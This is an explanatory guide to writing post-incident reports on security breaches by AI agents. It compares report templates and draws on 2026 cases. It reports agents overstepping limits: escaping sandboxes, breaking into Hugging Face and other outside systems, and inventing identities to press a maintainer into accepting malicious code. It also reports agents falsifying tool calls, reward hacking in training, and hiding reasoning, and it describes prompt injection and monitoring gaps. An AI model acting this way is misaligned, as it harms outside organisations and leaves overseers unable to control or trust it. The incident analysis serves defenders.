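# Post-incident reports for security breaches involving AI agents

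## What a post-incident report is and what an AI agent changes

A post-incident report is an organisation's written account of what went wrong with its systems, why it happened, what staff did about it and what they will change. Software companies usually call it a post-mortem. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of guidance for the engineers who keep the company's services running, defines it as a record of the incident, its impact, the actions that resolved it, the root causes (conditions whose removal would prevent similar incidents) and the follow-up work. Google's teams decide in advance which incidents require a report, including any loss of data and any monitoring failure that left people to find the problem by hand.

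Security teams routinely write these reports about human intruders. In the summer of 2026, several organisations had to write them about AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps.

Responders usually produce other documents before the report, including a live incident log that they keep while they work. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, advises them to track a summary of the incident, the status and expected time frame of each assigned action, the next steps, and any indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that others can use to check whether the same intruder breached their systems. The log is useful source material for the report because it records what responders thought at the time, including what they got wrong, but it can't replace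 the report because it lacks hindsight.

The first public notice is for people who may need to act at once. A typical example is *Security incident disclosure* (2026) from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Published on 16 July 2026, it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the platform's infrastructure, and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data, and did not know which language model the agent system used.

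A regulatory filing goes to an authority because the law requires it, and the law sets the deadline and much of the content. It can overlap heavily with a post-incident report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, though the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis.

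### An agent and the record it leaves

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The language model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, gives it the traveller's instructions, offers it tools such as a flight search and a payment form, and carries out the actions it requests. Each of those actions is a tool call. Before a call, the model typically writes some reasoning about what to do next, called its chain of thought. After the call, it reads the result and either continues or stops. A run is one attempt from start to finish. The transcript, which engineers also call a trace or trajectory, is the stored record of a run, including the instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. If five hundred travellers ask for flights, the harness starts five hundred runs of the same model, normally with no contact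 between them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the difference between a transcript and an outcome. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a transcript gives breach investigators evidence of what an agent did, but they still have to compare it with the systems the agent touched.

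### The main cases

Most of the published material comes from three sets of events in 2026. All began in cybersecurity tests, in which a developer or evaluator gives an agent a hacking exercise to measure its ability. These tests often run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from other systems.

In July, agents running two OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July and published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, the evaluation group METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with the AI safety organisation Redwood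 Research.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered on 28 July that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent invented identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

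Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had searched its past test runs and found that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

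Meta disclosed a breach of the same kind within the same month, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*. The three main cases are unusual because the organisations running the agents were AI developers or specialist testers, had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards, and held the transcripts. This matters for anyone using the cases as models, because a company that rents an agent from a supplier may have far less information to work with.

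### Three roles in a breach

In each of these cases, the agent went beyond its task and attacked organisations that nobody had told it to attack. The travel agent would also be going beyond its task if it found no affordable seat and logged in with another customer's password that it had come across. Researchers call this misaligned behaviour, meaning that a model acts against what its developer or user intended.

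An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting text that the agent treats as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. For example, someone might add a line to a hotel's web page telling any agent that reads it to forward the traveller's passport details. Ezell and colleagues cite a demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which security testers put instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

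In the remaining case, an attacker operates the agent from the start and gives it a target. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* covers the best-known example. Anthropic found that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology firms and government agencies.

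The agent's role in the breach determines where the evidence is. When an agent exceeds its task, whoever ran it has the instructions and the transcript. When an agent is hijacked, the key evidence is the planted text, which may be on a third party's website and may disappear. When an attacker runs the agent, the attacker wrote the instructions, and the victim may see only the traffic that reaches its systems.

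A victim may not be able to tell which role an agent played. On 16 July Hugging Face described an attacker bound by no usage policy, and wondered whether the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or was running a freely downloadable one. On 20 July OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test agents, which no human had directed at Hugging Face. A victim's early report should leave the agent's role open until someone has identified the operator.

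Roles can also mix within one incident, because an agent that has exceeded its task can do to another agent roughly what a hijacker would. The agents in OpenAI's tests left one another requests and assignments, and METR noted that the recipients may have taken these for instructions. At AISI, one agent left public messages on GitHub with directions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

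### What the reports are for, and where the purposes conflict

Google's engineers write post-mortems to learn from them, which they believe requires a report without blame. Staff who expect punishment keep problems to themselves, so the writer assumes that everyone acted in good faith on the information they had, and asks why that information was incomplete or wrong. Google Cloud's *Conduct thorough postmortems* gives customers the same advice. Anthropic invoked the principle in July when it said that many factors had contributed, some of them on its partner's side, but that it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

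Blamelessness protects people, and it is not obvious that it should extend to a model. Google argues that an organisation can fix systems but not people. A model counts as a system here because its developer can retrain or withdraw it, so a report can state plainly that an agent deceived a maintainer. The greater danger is that a report blames a misbehaving model for decisions that staff made. AISI avoided this by also listing its own failure to reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models grew more capable.

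Holding a company accountable for a breach can discourage it from being candid about what went wrong. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Colleagues need such admissions to learn from the incident, but lawyers can also use them. The missed signals made the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which also reported that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena that week and that other states had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

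Outside investigators also face pressures that can affect what they write. METR disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. A reader can reasonably trust those conclusions and still wonder whether the worry affected what the report emphasized.

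The remaining purpose is to warn others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and Hugging Face briefed 650 corporate security chiefs on its experience. Warnings are most useful when they are early and detailed. NIST advises organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them, often before recovery is complete. But early accounts contain gaps, as Hugging Face's first notice did, and detail can harm third parties. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the organisations its models had broken into.

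No company lists protecting its reputation among the purposes of a post-incident report, though that concern plainly affects these reports. OpenAI devoted part of its report to evidence that the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught the behaviour. Anthropic ended its account with a list of ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Both points may be correct, but an independent reader would want to check them.

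### What changes when the actor is an agent

After an ordinary intrusion, investigators infer the intruder's aims from its actions, as Hugging Face had to do here. Its staff reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs they had recovered, according to the technical timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Adrien Carreira, one of the staff, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been mapping out what it could do. OpenAI could also read the agents' reasoning. One agent had written that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then that the goal was still to find a solution.

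In one of Anthropic's cases, by contrast, Mythos 5 wrote early in the run that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed the year 2026, and published the package. The actions in the two cases look much the same from outside, but the reasoning suggests that the agent disregarded a limit in the first case and acted on a false belief in the second. These problems need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases usually lack records of an agent's reasoning, because contributions are voluntary and the material is sensitive.

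However, an agent's reasoning text is much weaker evidence than a confession. Even with the transcripts, AISI could not establish when its agent understood that it was acting on real people. Training can also make the text less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. The record of actions has weaknesses too. METR found that agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and that most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The falsifications were small tests, apparently aimed at an automated scorer rather than human readers, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Human intruders also tamper with logs, but when the intruder is an AI agent, the transcript it may have falsified is also the main source for the report.

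An incident can also involve many agents. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages during the OpenAI incident, about 700 of which joined the attack. If one run found a password and another used it, it would be misleading to write that "the agent" did both. The report has to attribute actions to particular runs and also explain how the group worked. No small team can read all the text that so many agents produce unaided, and METR's investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered often unreliable.

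Rerunning an AI agent is also less informative than rerunning ordinary software. A faulty program will often fail again under the same conditions, but a language model's output involves chance, so two runs with the same instructions can diverge. AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs of its challenge. The runs differed in model and in some settings, but even with Mythos 5, most runs stayed in scope. One repeat that stays in scope therefore proves little. Many of the causes in such a report will be contributing factors, conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful, and their effect is most accurately stated as a change in the odds.

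Finally, part of the cause may predate the test by weeks or months. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. OpenAI found a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent broke through the test set-up, copied the original library and received the reward. OpenAI measured an increase in this kind of probing during one of the training runs behind the research model, but wrote only that this may have contributed to the later behaviour. METR's agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour originated in training, so the explanation rests on OpenAI's own analysis. METR had already called for investigations of how such "motives" arise from training and deployment, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder reported in July.

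A company that deploys somebody else's model cannot write this part of the report. A developer that writes it has to judge how much weight to give it. Anthropic classed its own incidents as closer to harness and operational failures than to a failure of the model's alignment, but acknowledged that the distinction is not sharp. It also thought that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever the model believed about its surroundings, and planned more training to address this.

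## Published templates and what each asks for

Most templates for post-incident reports predate AI agents. Security teams wrote some for breaches by human intruders, and engineers who run large online services wrote others for accidental software failures. Guidance for AI systems is newer, and the most detailed US government guidance on incidents caused by agents dates from October 2026.

### NIST's incident response guide

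NIST first published SP 800-61, its guide to handling computer security incidents, in 2004. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guide back to a 1991 publication and lists revisions in 2012 and 2025.

Revision 2, from 2012, is the one with questions that a writer can answer directly. It recommends a meeting within several days of the end of a major incident, at which everyone involved works through nine questions:

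- What exactly happened, and when?
- How well did staff and managers perform, and were the written procedures adequate?
- What information did they need sooner?
- Did anything they did get in the way of recovery?
- What would they do differently next time?
- How could they have shared information better with other organisations?
- What corrective actions would prevent similar incidents?
- What warning signs should they watch for?
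- What further tools or resources do they need?

Most of these questions are about the response rather than the intrusion itself. If the flight-booking agent logged in with another customer's password, the travel company could answer all nine questions without stating what instructions the agent had or why it had access to the password.

Revision 2 also recommends a follow-up report with a timestamped chronology and a monetary estimate of the damage, partly because lawyers may need both. Elsewhere it suggests comparing the first estimate of the impact with the final one, which would help readers of public reports too. For example, Hugging Face's first notice left open whether the intruder had reached customer data. A later report that compared the early and final estimates would show readers how much the company's understanding had changed.

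Revision 3, from 2025, drops the list of questions. NIST rebuilt the guide around its Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security outcomes, because it judged that technologies and organisations vary too much for one fixed set of instructions. Nelson describes the guide as a profile of that framework for every organisation's incident response teams. Staff now look for lessons throughout an incident, whereas revision 2 left most of this work to the end. They still write an after-action report on the incident, the response, the recovery and the lessons. Investigators also record their own actions and preserve the integrity and origin of those records.

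Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-61 suits a manager designing an incident programme. Someone who has to draft a report soon will get more help from the 2012 version's questions, even though revision 3 has formally replaced them. Practitioners also still think in the older structure. In an abstract for a May workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, described SP 800-61 by its four phases, from preparation to post-incident work. He also warned that organisations were deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their response plans.

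### ISO/IEC 27035 and CISA's playbook

ISO/IEC 27035, the international standard for managing security incidents, divides the work into five phases: planning and preparation, detection and reporting, assessment and decision, response, and learning lessons. In the assessment phase, staff decide whether an event (a sign that something may be wrong) counts as an incident.

The second part of the standard includes sample forms. The incident form has separate entries for when the incident occurred, when someone discovered it and when someone reported it. Separating them is useful because a single "date of incident" can hide weeks in which nobody noticed the problem. Other entries cover the affected assets, the harm to the business, the cost of recovery, and the actions taken, planned or still outstanding.

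The form also has boxes for the perpetrator, such as a person, an organised group or nobody, and for the motive, such as financial gain or revenge. These options don't suit an agent that exceeds its task. "No perpetrator" would put OpenAI's agents in the same category as an equipment failure, while naming OpenAI would imply that the company wanted the attack. A writer using this form can leave these boxes blank and use the free-text description to identify the operator and the model and give any evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

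CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an incident response playbook for federal civilian agencies in 2021. It includes a checklist with columns for the action taken and the date completed. Staff who fill it in during the incident will already have much of the response section of their report. After recovery, they confirm that they have removed or reduced the root cause, then look for problems in infrastructure, policy, roles, training and tools. The checklist is a record of tasks, so an agency that wants a readable account of the incident needs another template.

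### Google's post-mortem

Google's template is the easiest to copy because the company published it with a completed example. In the example, which is invented, a newly discovered sonnet sends so many readers to a Shakespeare search service that it goes down for 66 minutes and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries.

The example opens with short entries for the summary, impact, root causes, trigger, resolution and detection. A table then lists the actions, with a type (such as prevention or mitigation), an owner and a tracking number for each. The lessons and a timeline to the minute come next.

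It helps to separate the trigger from the root causes. In the example, the trigger is the surge in traffic. The root causes are the exceptional load combined with a software fault that leaked resources whenever a search term was missing from Shakespeare's works. The fault was already there, but nobody noticed it at normal traffic. The same division works for incidents involving agents. In Anthropic's incidents, the trigger was the start of a test run, and one root cause was the misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, which predated the runs.

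Google sorts the lessons under three headings: what went well, what went wrong and "where we got lucky". The third is rare in security templates but useful for incidents involving agents. In AISI's case, the GitHub maintainer's refusal limited the damage, but AISI had no control over it, so it belongs under the third heading. Otherwise a reader may take the limited harm as evidence that the safeguards worked.

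The detection entry also deserves more than a line when an agent is involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. If a report states who or what raised the alarm, readers can tell whether the monitoring worked or an outsider noticed the breach first.

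Google also uses post-mortems for drills. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes a role-playing exercise, which Google calls the Wheel of Misfortune, in which teams can re-create real production incidents. A writer can therefore test a timeline by checking whether a colleague could play through the incident from it. The timeline should show what responders could see at each moment, including the false leads.

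The template is written as if the company had harmed mainly its own service. It has no entries for other organisations the incident damaged, the preservation of evidence, or the intruder's identity, so a security team that adopts it has to add all three.

### Blameless reporting

Google's engineers took the idea of a blameless report from medicine and aviation, where investigators depend on nurses and pilots to describe their own mistakes. John Allspaw set out an influential version for software in 2012, while at the online marketplace Etsy. In Allspaw's version, an engineer whose action contributed to an outage describes what they did and when, what effects they saw, and what they had expected and assumed. In return, the company promises not to punish them for the account.

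This encourages candour and also directs the investigation to whatever made the action look sensible at the time, such as a misleading display or an outdated instruction. Dismissing the engineer leaves that problem in place for the next person.

Critics object that a blameless report can easily leave out the people responsible for decisions. "The test environment had internet access" blames nobody, but somebody either decided on that access or failed to check it, and a reader can't tell whether it was a junior engineer in a hurry or an executive who had read the risk assessment. People outside the company also object that staff are protected in exchange for candour, an arrangement to which the organisation whose systems an agent broke into never agreed.

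Safety researchers answer with what they call a just culture, in which honest mistakes go unpunished but a conscious decision to ignore a serious risk can lead to discipline, through a process separate from the report. A writer can follow the same principle by leaving out names but keeping roles and decisions. For example, the writer might state that the head of evaluations approved open internet access in March because earlier models had been unable to misuse it. This deals with the missing decisions but does much less for outside victims, who may want compensation or proof that somebody senior has answered for the breach. They need a court, a regulator or a settlement for that, and a blameless report can only give them accurate facts to use there.

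Part of the argument changes when the actor is a model. A model does not stay silent to protect its job, so a promise of immunity would achieve nothing. Interviewing the model also helps little, because a new run normally has no memory of the old one and its explanation would be a guess based on the transcript the investigator supplied.

The blameless method does suit the people who set the agent's permissions. In the password example, the report can state plainly that the agent used another customer's login. It should then explain, for each permission, which role granted it and why, what that person expected the agent to do with it, and whether anyone reviewed it when the company moved to a more capable model. A report that stops at "the model misbehaved" or "an engineer misconfigured the sandbox" leaves these questions unanswered. Sidhu and colleagues list organisational records that could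 help answer them, including documented safeguards, registers of assumptions about risk, and the routes by which staff approve or escalate decisions.

### Early guidance for AI incidents

Several organisations decided that general templates were not enough for AI. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address problems specific to AI, such as decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. Staff who cannot tell how far an incident extends may fail to account for it properly and may shut down far more than necessary.

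IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has promoted a 2024 guidebook that connects ordinary security response with AI failures (IQT, 2026). In one of the guidebook's practice scenarios, which involves no intruder, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector after someone has used it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. A security form that assumes a system was compromised would have little space to describe this kind of incident.

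CISA used a security-focused definition of an incident in an exercise it held for more than 50 AI experts at a Microsoft site in Virginia. The definition, as quoted by SecurityWeek, covered events that jeopardise an AI system, any other system that the AI enables or creates, or the information stored on them. It works for a hijacked office assistant, where an attacker has compromised the AI system itself, but less well for OpenAI's agents, because most of the harm fell on an outside company.

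At its May 2026 workshop, NIST proposed splitting the subject into two workstreams. One would update security practice for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. The summer's breaches combined the two. An AI system malfunctioned, in that it did something its operator had not asked for, and the result was a conventional intrusion into someone else's network.

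### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

The US government responded on 16 October 2026 with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA, the US signals intelligence service) and CISA. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

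The document uses the term "super intelligence" throughout. Johnson (2026) explains in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that this is now the government's preferred term for AI. The document defines "agent" in the usual way, so a reader can substitute "AI" for "super intelligence" without changing the meaning.

The ten practices follow the course of an incident:

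| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place. 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them. |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and stop the unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Check and improve containment before restarting any agents. |
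| Report | 8. Work with the parties affected. 9. Inform the government. 10. Publish information about the incident. |

This process starts with a control incident, which the agencies define as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that set the limits of its task or keep it under human oversight. The limits can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator never wrote down a rule such as "do not attack Hugging Face". An incident can happen entirely inside the operator's own systems. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

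The press release announcing the guidance (NSA, 2026) defines a control incident more loosely, as one in which agents take significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and then stops without touching anything else has caused a control incident under the document's definition, but arguably not under the press release's. Report writers should use the document's definition, since an escape without outside victims is the kind of event that might have warned OpenAI or AISI earlier.

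The agencies do not count an agent's actions as "uninstructed" if an outsider hijacked it through prompt injection. They treat those actions as instructed by the attacker, and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same reasoning would exclude cases where an attacker runs the agent from the start. The definition therefore covers only agents that exceed their task. A company whose assistant leaked files because of a malicious email still has a security incident to report, but it should report it as an attack.

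How to apply the definition is less clear when agents instruct one another. The document requires that neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the action. The requests agents exchanged in OpenAI's tests are a hard case because another agent in the same test is not obviously either one. The sensible course is to treat the group as the actor and describe the messages. Otherwise, a whole incident would fall outside the definition whenever one agent passed the idea to the next.

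**Records.** The fifth practice covers evidence, and some of the preparatory measures determine how much there will be. Operators should give agents instructions that clearly identify the task's scope and any restrictions, and write a control policy that sets out intended responses to defined scenarios. If both documents exist before the incident, the report's writer can quote them to show where the agent or the staff departed from them, rather than having to reconstruct what everyone thought the rules were.

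The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning computing environments that the operator discards after a task, to prevent agents from leaving things behind for later runs. Discarding an environment can also destroy traces of what the agent did. An organisation that follows this advice and the advice to preserve evidence has to copy the records elsewhere before it deletes anything. The section on preserving evidence lists these records.

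**Reporting.** The last three practices cover reporting to affected parties, government and the public, who each need a different document. A victim needs technical detail quickly, an authority needs whatever the law specifies, and the public account can wait until the organisation understands the causes. The guidance also calls for a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Such a channel would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face announced an intrusion without knowing who was behind it and OpenAI made the connection four days later. An operator's report should record when the first outside message arrived and how long it took to reach someone who could act on it.

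Operators should also set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses in advance. The agencies still list incident severity scores as future work, so two companies could grade the same escape differently. A report that uses a grade should print the scale beside it. The threshold matters because there may be many minor cases. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer.

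According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after staff have told them the risks. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Most reports would have a better response section if they addressed both points by naming the role that authorised the restart, listing the risks that person knew about, and stating which alerts a human had reviewed.

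The guidance also changes what counts as an honest mistake. Under it, operators should design security controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Before 2026, an engineer who left a gap in a sandbox could fairly say that nobody expected the model to look for it. That explanation is much weaker now, and a report that relies on it should state why the team had not prepared.

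Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, warned that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The inbound channel and the practice on affected parties partly address this, but both depend on the operator choosing to follow voluntary advice. The guidance is also written mainly for organisations that run agents, so a company that finds an unknown agent in its network still has to start from the general security templates.

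NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists an update of SP 800-61 among the agency's areas for future work, along with evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) is a finished report that other organisations can imitate. The alliance, an industry body, produced it through its community of chief information security officers for peers whose companies already use AI agents, and hundreds of security chiefs reviewed it. It came out on 27 July, six days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach and a month before OpenAI's technical report.

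Unlike an operator's report, it describes signs that an intruder is an AI agent, including parallel actions, needless repetition, invented details in the logs and routes that a human attacker would be unlikely to take. None of the general templates has an entry for these signs, though they may be a victim's only way to work out what kind of intruder it faces. The signs can suggest that an agent was involved, but they cannot show who was running it or whether anyone had told it to attack.

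The alliance also identifies what worked in the response: replacing credentials in bulk, using infrastructure that staff rebuild rather than repair in place, and reconstructing the timeline with the help of AI. It groups its recommendations into actions for this week, this month and this quarter. Google's template would also require an owner for each action. An industry body can't assign work inside other companies, so a security chief who borrows the list has to add the owners.

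The alliance wrote its post-mortem as an outsider. It states that no human directed the attack, but only OpenAI held the instructions and transcripts that could establish this. The title rightly calls the post-mortem "initial", and the later reports from OpenAI and METR are better sources on what the agents did and why. The alliance's document is more useful on matters that OpenAI and METR had less reason to cover, such as cyber insurance, liability and legal discovery (the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain each other's documents).

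### Forms for reporting AI incidents

Policy bodies have designed forms for reporting AI incidents of every kind, from medical errors to biased decisions. Sidhu and colleagues compared three of these forms, published by the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University). Their comparison is a good guide to the entries that cause problems.

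The Commission asks for the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected, but does not formally define them. The end could be the day the harm stopped or the day engineers fixed the system. For an agent, these may be far apart, since the agent can stop within hours while its stolen credentials stay valid for weeks. Sidhu and colleagues suggest handling uncertain dates by marking each one as known, estimated or unknown.

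The forms also differ in how they identify the AI system. The Commission asks for product identifiers and software versions, CSET asks for technical documents such as model cards (a developer's description of a model and its limits), and the OECD asks for the context of use, including the system's autonomy and whether several systems interacted. A report on an agent needs details from all three, because a model's name and version do little to explain a breach if the reader doesn't know what tools the harness provided.

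The Commission initially asks only for a description of what went wrong and its likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to the final report. The OECD and CSET ask for detailed categories of cause from the start, such as human error, misuse or overreliance. The Commission's approach is safer for incidents involving agents, because first impressions of the cause can be wrong. The Hugging Face breach looked like an attack by an unknown outsider in its first days, so anyone required to choose a category then would have chosen "intentional misuse".

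### The templates compared

The table compares the main templates with the fields that a report on an agent needs. The joint guidance is a set of practices, so its column gives the number of the practice that would cover each field. The last column covers only the subjects that Sidhu and colleagues compared.

| Field | SP 800-61, revision 2 | ISO/IEC 27035 form | CISA playbook | Google post-mortem | NIST, NSA and CISA | Forms compared by Sidhu and colleagues |
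|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 10 | Not compared |
| Impact | Yes, with cost | Yes, with cost | Yes | Yes, on own service | 2 (severity), 8 | Yes, by type of harm |
| Timeline | Yes | Key dates | Dates of response steps | Yes, to the minute | 5 | Key dates |
| Causes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with trigger | 5 | Yes |
| Response | Yes, in most detail | Yes | Yes, as a checklist | Yes | 6, 7 | Not compared |
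| Actions with owners | Actions only | Actions | Actions | Yes | 7 | Not compared |
| Model and harness version | No | No | No | No | 5 | Software version or model card |
| Permissions | No | No | No | No | 1 | Partly, as autonomy and rights of use |
| Transcripts | No | No | No | No | 5 | No |

Google's format is the best base for engineers who have to fix the system, because every action has an owner and the reasoning is easy to follow. Managers who want to know how well their staff responded will learn more from the nine questions in SP 800-61. The ISO form suits auditors and multinational companies, which need comparable records across many incidents. Federal agencies will normally use CISA's checklist. A developer or tester of agents can use the October practices to check that the report covers the whole incident. The Cloud Security Alliance is the best starting point for a security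 chief at a company that was not involved.

None of these templates is enough on its own for a breach by an agent. A workable combination is Google's structure, with the nine questions in the response section and added sections for the agent's instructions, permissions, versions and transcripts. US state laws will not make up for what the templates lack, because they require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep particular evidence (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

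Even that combination omits the number of comparable runs that stayed within their task. The general templates have no entry for it, and neither do the fields that Sidhu and colleagues compared. Without that number, readers can't tell a rare event from a regular one. AISI's 10 out-of-scope runs were out of 122, a much lower rate than 10 out of 12 would be. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures of the same kind count as one incident or many, which no form has settled. A writer can avoid the dispute by giving the number of runs, agents and organisations affected.

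The forms also have no entry for differences between what the agent was told about its environment and what was true. In Anthropic's incidents, the instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did. A form with separate boxes for "instructions" and "configuration" could record both correctly without anyone noticing the conflict. The forms also have no entry for how investigators read the transcripts. When AI agents do much of the reading, as they did for METR, the report should state which passages a person checked and how often the AI readers were wrong.

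## Preserving and checking the record of what the agent did

Shutting down an agent's computing environment can destroy evidence, and rebuilding a hacked server overwrites the intruder's traces. OpenAI's staff faced this problem twice in July. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, the service that supplied the agents' software packages. According to OpenAI, they took the service offline and preserved its storage. On 20 July they found an account on an outside platform where agents had stored credentials and attack files, and saved the files before removing them from public view. Some of the credentials belonged to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. This overlap was an early sign that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

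### What to save, and in what order

If an agent is still attacking someone, stopping the attack comes first. Responders can often do this by cutting the agent's network connection and leaving its machine running, which gives them time to copy the memory and files. After that, it makes sense to start with the records that will disappear or change soonest:

1. Transcripts of every run that might be involved, with the raw reasoning rather than a summary of it. Copy them to storage that no agent can reach.
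2. Network logs and host logs (records kept by the machines themselves) that the agent could not write to. Many organisations overwrite these after days or weeks.
3. Logs from the agent's tools and from any service that several agents shared, plus anything the agents left on outside websites.
4. The agent's permissions and credentials as they stood during the run. Record them before revoking them.
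5. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, and all other instructions the run received.
6. The exact versions and settings of the harness and the model, with a stored copy of each.

The last two can wait only if the company keeps a history of every version. A team that edits its harness daily without keeping a history should save both immediately.

Even a complete copy can be unreliable if the agent had time to alter the records before they were copied. OpenAI's agents had used part of Artifactory as a message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. By then, agents had held administrator rights over the system for at least a day. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

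METR also saw no board messages from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a fresh installation of Artifactory. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased the old board, but its report describes preserving the old installation's storage, so it is unclear whether the earlier messages survive in that copy. A report can avoid this confusion by listing each preserved copy, when staff made it and what it contains.

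If each run has its own credential, investigators can trace a request to the run that made it without relying on the agent's own account. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential, so a log entry showing that credential was not enough to identify which agent had used it.

### What each record can show

Ezell and colleagues made a table that matches kinds of records to the kinds of causes they can reveal. The causes fall into three groups: how the developer built and set up the agent, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's own errors in carrying it out. The table below condenses theirs and adds examples.

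| Record | What it can show | Group of causes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that were unclear or encouraged the behaviour | Set-up |
| User's prompts | An ambiguous task, or one that conflicted with other instructions | Circumstances |
| Web pages, emails and files the agent read | Planted instructions or false information | Circumstances |
| Logs of each harness component | A filter that failed, or an error message that never reached the model | Set-up |
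| Reasoning | False assumptions, or a stated plan to break a rule | All three |
| Responses and actions | What the agent tried to do, and in what order | All three |
| Times, run identifiers and locations | Which entries belong together | All three |
| System documents and change logs | Whether a recent update introduced the problem | Set-up |
| Harness code and other system files | Faults in how the parts fit together | Set-up |
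| Model version, settings and access to the model | Mainly useful for reconstructing the incident | All three |
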